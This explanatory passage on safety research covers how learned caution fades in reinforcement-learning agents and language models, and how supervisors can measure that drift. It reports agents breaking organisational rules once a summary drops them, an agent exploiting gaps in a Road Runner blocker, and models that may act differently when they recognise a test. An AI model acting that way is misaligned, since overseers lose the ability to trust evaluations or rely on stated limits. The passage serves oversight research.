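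A new agent has many accidents, so the network learns to give dangerous actions low values. As the agent improves, accidents become rare, and safe steps replace the old accidents in the replay buffer, the store of past steps the network trains on. If the buffer holds the last million steps and the agent has one accident per 100,000 steps, the buffer contains about ten accidents, and a batch of 32 steps includes one only about once in 3,000 updates. After a million steps without an accident, the buffer contains none. Training then no longer keeps the dangerous action's estimated value low, and the agent may drift back to it. Keeping all past experience only slows this, because accidents still become an ever smaller share of the total. An agent with a separate table entry for every state wouldn't forget like this, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

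Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 up or down each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and dies. The DQN quickly learned to turn back before reaching the edge, but with more training it deteriorated into always moving up. In Cart-Pole, the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's accidents settled at a constant rate instead of falling to zero.

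Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, with its own two buffers. The last few states before each catastrophe go into a danger buffer and the other states into a safe one. The fear model always trains on batches drawn half from each, and its output $F(s)$ estimates how likely state $s$ is to lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. The DQN then learns from a reduced target,

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s'),$$

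where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the DQN's own estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear.

The half-and-half batches make this fear exaggerated and durable. Suppose one stored state in 1,000 is a danger state, and a particular state precedes a catastrophe one time in 100. A fear model that fits its batches perfectly will put that state's danger at 91 percent instead of 1 percent. Safe experience elsewhere doesn't dilute the danger states, because the danger buffer still supplies half of each batch. Only safe visits to that state, or to states the network treats as similar, reduce the fear.

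In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Agents also improved greatly in Cart-Pole, but only with a fear model that looked 20 steps ahead, because a warning five steps before the pole fell came too late. Results were mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model died less and scored more. In Seaquest it scored more but died about as often, perhaps because it was trading lives for points. In Freeway the plain DQN never scored in the time allowed, so the fear model's success there is evidence that it speeds up learning, not that it prevents forgetting.

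Exaggerating the danger lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if the fear model is accurate, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters danger states with probability at most $\varepsilon$. But the danger buffer starts empty, so the agent has to survive some catastrophes before the fear model can learn anything. The fear model therefore preserves caution about accidents the agent has survived, but gives no protection against a trap, from which the agent can't recover.

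### Learning as the cause of the relapse

An agent might also repeat a catastrophe because its choices are partly random. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) separated this cause from forgetting using the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a human blocked every attempt and gave the agent a penalty, and then a network that imitated the human took over. Once the agent had mastered the game, the researchers counted how often it still attempted the catastrophe.

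| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning stopped most of the agent's attempts at the forbidden action, and removing randomness as well stopped the rest. While the agent was still learning, its probability of taking that action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that received a penalty larger than the best possible score, but whose actions nobody blocked, still caused catastrophes at a low rate.

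A single update can change a lot, which makes such swings less surprising. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), one update in a typical DQN run on Atari changes the preferred action in about 10 percent of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the training batch. Dangerous states that the agent has learned to avoid fall into this group.

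The obvious remedy, replaying old accidents, has a mixed record. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some episodes from states that had led to crashes made it navigate more cautiously but didn't raise its average reward. Lipton and colleagues showed the DQN more of its past catastrophes and found no improvement. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), however, reports that keeping separate safe and unsafe buffers, with extra sampling from the unsafe one, effectively reduces forgetting. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), researchers removed an object from an agent's surroundings and tested whether its world-model still predicted the object correctly. Emptying the replay buffer made the model's errors much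 worse, while a large buffer that the agent kept revisiting prevented this.

A separate blocker can't forget once its training has stopped, but the agent it guards can move into situations where the blocker is unreliable. In the game Road Runner, an early version of Saunders and colleagues' blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to score by waiting in the top corner of the screen to be killed. The blocker had not learned to recognise this strategy, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker.

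### A penalty for what the data don't cover

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Suppose the warehouse's records contain 10,000 trips on the usual route, with an average reward of 0.6, and one trip on the ramp that earned 0.9. An agent that picks the highest average will take the ramp, though that single trip may have been lucky. When there are many actions to choose from, the one with the highest average often appears in only a few records.

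Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, correct for this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate:

$$\Gamma(x,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(x,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,a)},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{i}\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of numbers describing situation $x$ and action $a$, the sum runs over the recorded cases, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If each action has its own entry in the list, the penalty for an action that appears $n$ times is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is 1 for an untried action, 0.71 after one trial, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. Subtracting the penalty from the averages gives 0.59 for the usual route and 0.19 for the ramp.

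Cutting the penalty to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data, while cutting the robot's fear of battery fires to a tenth under a Beta prior takes ten times as much. The penalty also depends only on how much the agent knows, so it is the same after 100 good trips as after 100 bad ones. It stays at its maximum for any action that never appears in the records, much as the dogmatic prior's fear survives when the agent never leaves its path.

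Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along that policy's path. Good records of what the best policy does are therefore enough, even if they cover everything else poorly. The drawback, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that the agent avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high.

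### How networks blur the count

Counting works only if the agent can treat actions as separate. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has to generalise from what it has seen, and Jin and colleagues' formula shows what this does to the penalty. Describe the usual route and the ramp by two lists of length 1, and let $\rho$ be their overlap (their inner product). After $n$ trips on the usual route and none on the ramp, the ramp's penalty is

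$$\beta\sqrt{1-\rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+1}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this never falls below 0.86. With $\rho=0.99$, it falls to about 0.14, even though the robot has never been on the ramp. The drop is justified if the descriptions include everything that matters. But if the ramp has rusted bolts and the descriptions omit them, the robot has lost most of its pessimism through experience unrelated to the bolts.

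A neural network learns its own descriptions, so nobody can directly measure how much they overlap. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks that start with different random weights and learn from the same data. They should agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so an agent can subtract the spread of their estimates as a penalty.

Each network in the ensemble trains partly on estimates of what later states are worth, and many methods give all the networks the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, proved that sharing a target can turn the penalty into a bonus, which happened in 221 of 1,000 simulations with a small linear model. This can't happen if each network computes its own targets. Their algorithm based on independent networks did far better than earlier methods on difficult maze tasks, and approximations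 that needed less computation than a full ensemble did not match it.

Independent networks can still be too similar. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simple ensemble with so little diversity that it underestimated uncertainty and favoured actions outside the data. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) calls diversity a major challenge for the whole approach.

The underlying difficulty is that an ordinary ensemble has no prior. If every recorded reward is zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed. In the same way, networks that have seen only uneventful shifts might all predict that an untried action is uneventful. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function $p_k$ to each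 network:

$$Q_k(x)=f_k(x)+p_k(x).$$

Training changes only $f_k$. Where there are data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for the random function $p_k$, so the ensemble members agree. Far from the data, their predictions differ because their random functions differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found the random functions crucial for improving on plain ensembles.

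Osband and colleagues wanted disagreement among the ensemble's networks to encourage exploration. Subtracting that disagreement from the value estimate makes the agent cautious instead. Further training can't change the fixed prior network $p_k$, so it is more durable than a fear stored in the trained weights. But the caution still disappears if the trained network $f_k$ generalises so broadly that it cancels $p_k$ at the untried ramp too.

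### Language models after further training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and often fine-tune them afterward by training them on other material. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the material is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites 2024 work in which fine-tuning on data with no harmful content sharply raised the rate of unsafe answers, sometimes to its maximum after about 100 examples.

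The type of training matters. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used 1,418 harmful or controversial prompts to compare models before and after extra training in mathematics or programming. Two models trained to imitate written solutions gave harmful answers 25 percentage points more often than the model they started from. Six trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, gave them 3 points less often on average.

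That average makes reinforcement look a little safer than it was. The fall came from two versions of a mathematics model that had never been very cautious and initially gave harmful answers to 63 percent of the largest prompt set. On the same set, the other four models became 0.6 to 5.8 points more harmful, still much less than the increases of 18 and 40 points in the two imitators. The imitators had also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

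Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, keeping the method fixed and varying the subtly harmful share from none to all. Correct advice changed their behaviour far less than harmful advice, which made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers did not shift until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the share grew, in line with readings of the network's internal state. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still hid some of the shift. An operator who tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would release a model with a shift that the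 test had not detected.

### Language models during long tasks

A model's behaviour can also change within a single task, while its weights stay the same. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave models harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80 percent and fell to 10 percent according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. These figures are hard to read as changes in caution, because the padding also damaged ability. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero.

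Language models can stop following instructions in the same way. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models formatting rules early in a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 but only 33 percent at turn 16. It always included a required incident number, so checking only for the number would have missed the decline. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. Whether bans that matter for safety decay at the same rate is untested.

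An instruction can also vanish altogether, because software that runs long tasks often replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how this affects rules stated there, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Seven models never broke a rule while it was visible, but after a summary they broke 30 percent of them. They broke none that the summary had kept. Violations rose most, by 50 points, for rules particular to one organisation, and by 6 points for things the models had learned in training to refuse. Putting the rules back after every summary took about 47 tokens and ended the violations, so the models were still disposed to follow the rules they had lost.

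### How far the comparison with a prior goes

For reinforcement training of the kind Cho and colleagues studied, the comparison with Bayes' rule is mathematically close. The training rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If it ran to its optimum, the probability of producing a line of reasoning $r$ in reply to a prompt would be

$$p^{*}(r)\;\propto\;p_{\text{start}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta},$$

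where $g(r)$ is the chance that $r$ earns the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The starting model plays the part of the prior and the exponential plays the part of the likelihood. If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning earn the reward equally often, their odds stay the same, as with a world-model and its untested twin.

But this protection is fragile. Cho and colleagues' largest run used a $\beta$ of 0.001, at which a one-percentage-point advantage in success would multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, although their training stopped well before any such optimum. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for mathematics problems and dangerous requests.

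In other respects the comparison is only an analogy. A model may become less cautious because bold answers receive more reward, which is not evidence that the danger is smaller. A model can also refuse without representing any world in which the catastrophe happens, so a refusal can't be read as a probability of catastrophe. Losing a rule in a summary has no Bayesian counterpart, because an exact Bayesian agent conditions on its whole history.

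### Measurements that would reveal fading

A cautious agent rarely meets the danger, so its ordinary record is little evidence of how it would act if it did. Its supervisors can test it on dangerous options in simulation, or block its attempts and count them, as Saunders and colleagues did. Measuring the agent's probability of taking the dangerous action gives an earlier warning than waiting for an attempt. The tests have to be frequent, because a probability that swings between one in a billion and 0.3 can be near zero during any one test. The agent also must not train on the test cases, or it may learn to avoid only those.

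If an agent has a mentor, supervisors can track how often it asks for help. The overall rate should fall as the agent learns, so a fall alone doesn't show that it is becoming less cautious. Supervisors also need to test it on a set of unfamiliar situations that it never trains on. If it used to ask for help in 90 percent of these and now asks in 40 percent, either its caution is fading or it has learned something elsewhere that applies to them. A matching set of harmless tasks helps supervisors avoid mistaking general failure for caution, since Hadeliya and colleagues' results show that a model can refuse more simply because it is failing at everything.

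The most direct check is to put the same questions to the current agent and a saved earlier copy. Kaplan first compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is only noise, then measures models given a known amount of harmful training to see how small a shift the test can detect. The test needs many answers because the rates are often tiny. If bad answers rise from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, 1,000 independent answers from each copy will include about 4 and 9 bad ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers each, the counts would be about 40 and 90, which is too large a difference to be chance. Even 300 answers without a bad one are still compatible with a true rate of 1 percent.

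Each kind of caution should be scored separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't move, although two had clearly shifted. The comparison should also cover the settings people will use, including with reasoning on and off. The main weakness of the comparison is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Kaplan's most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, but that doesn't rule the problem out.
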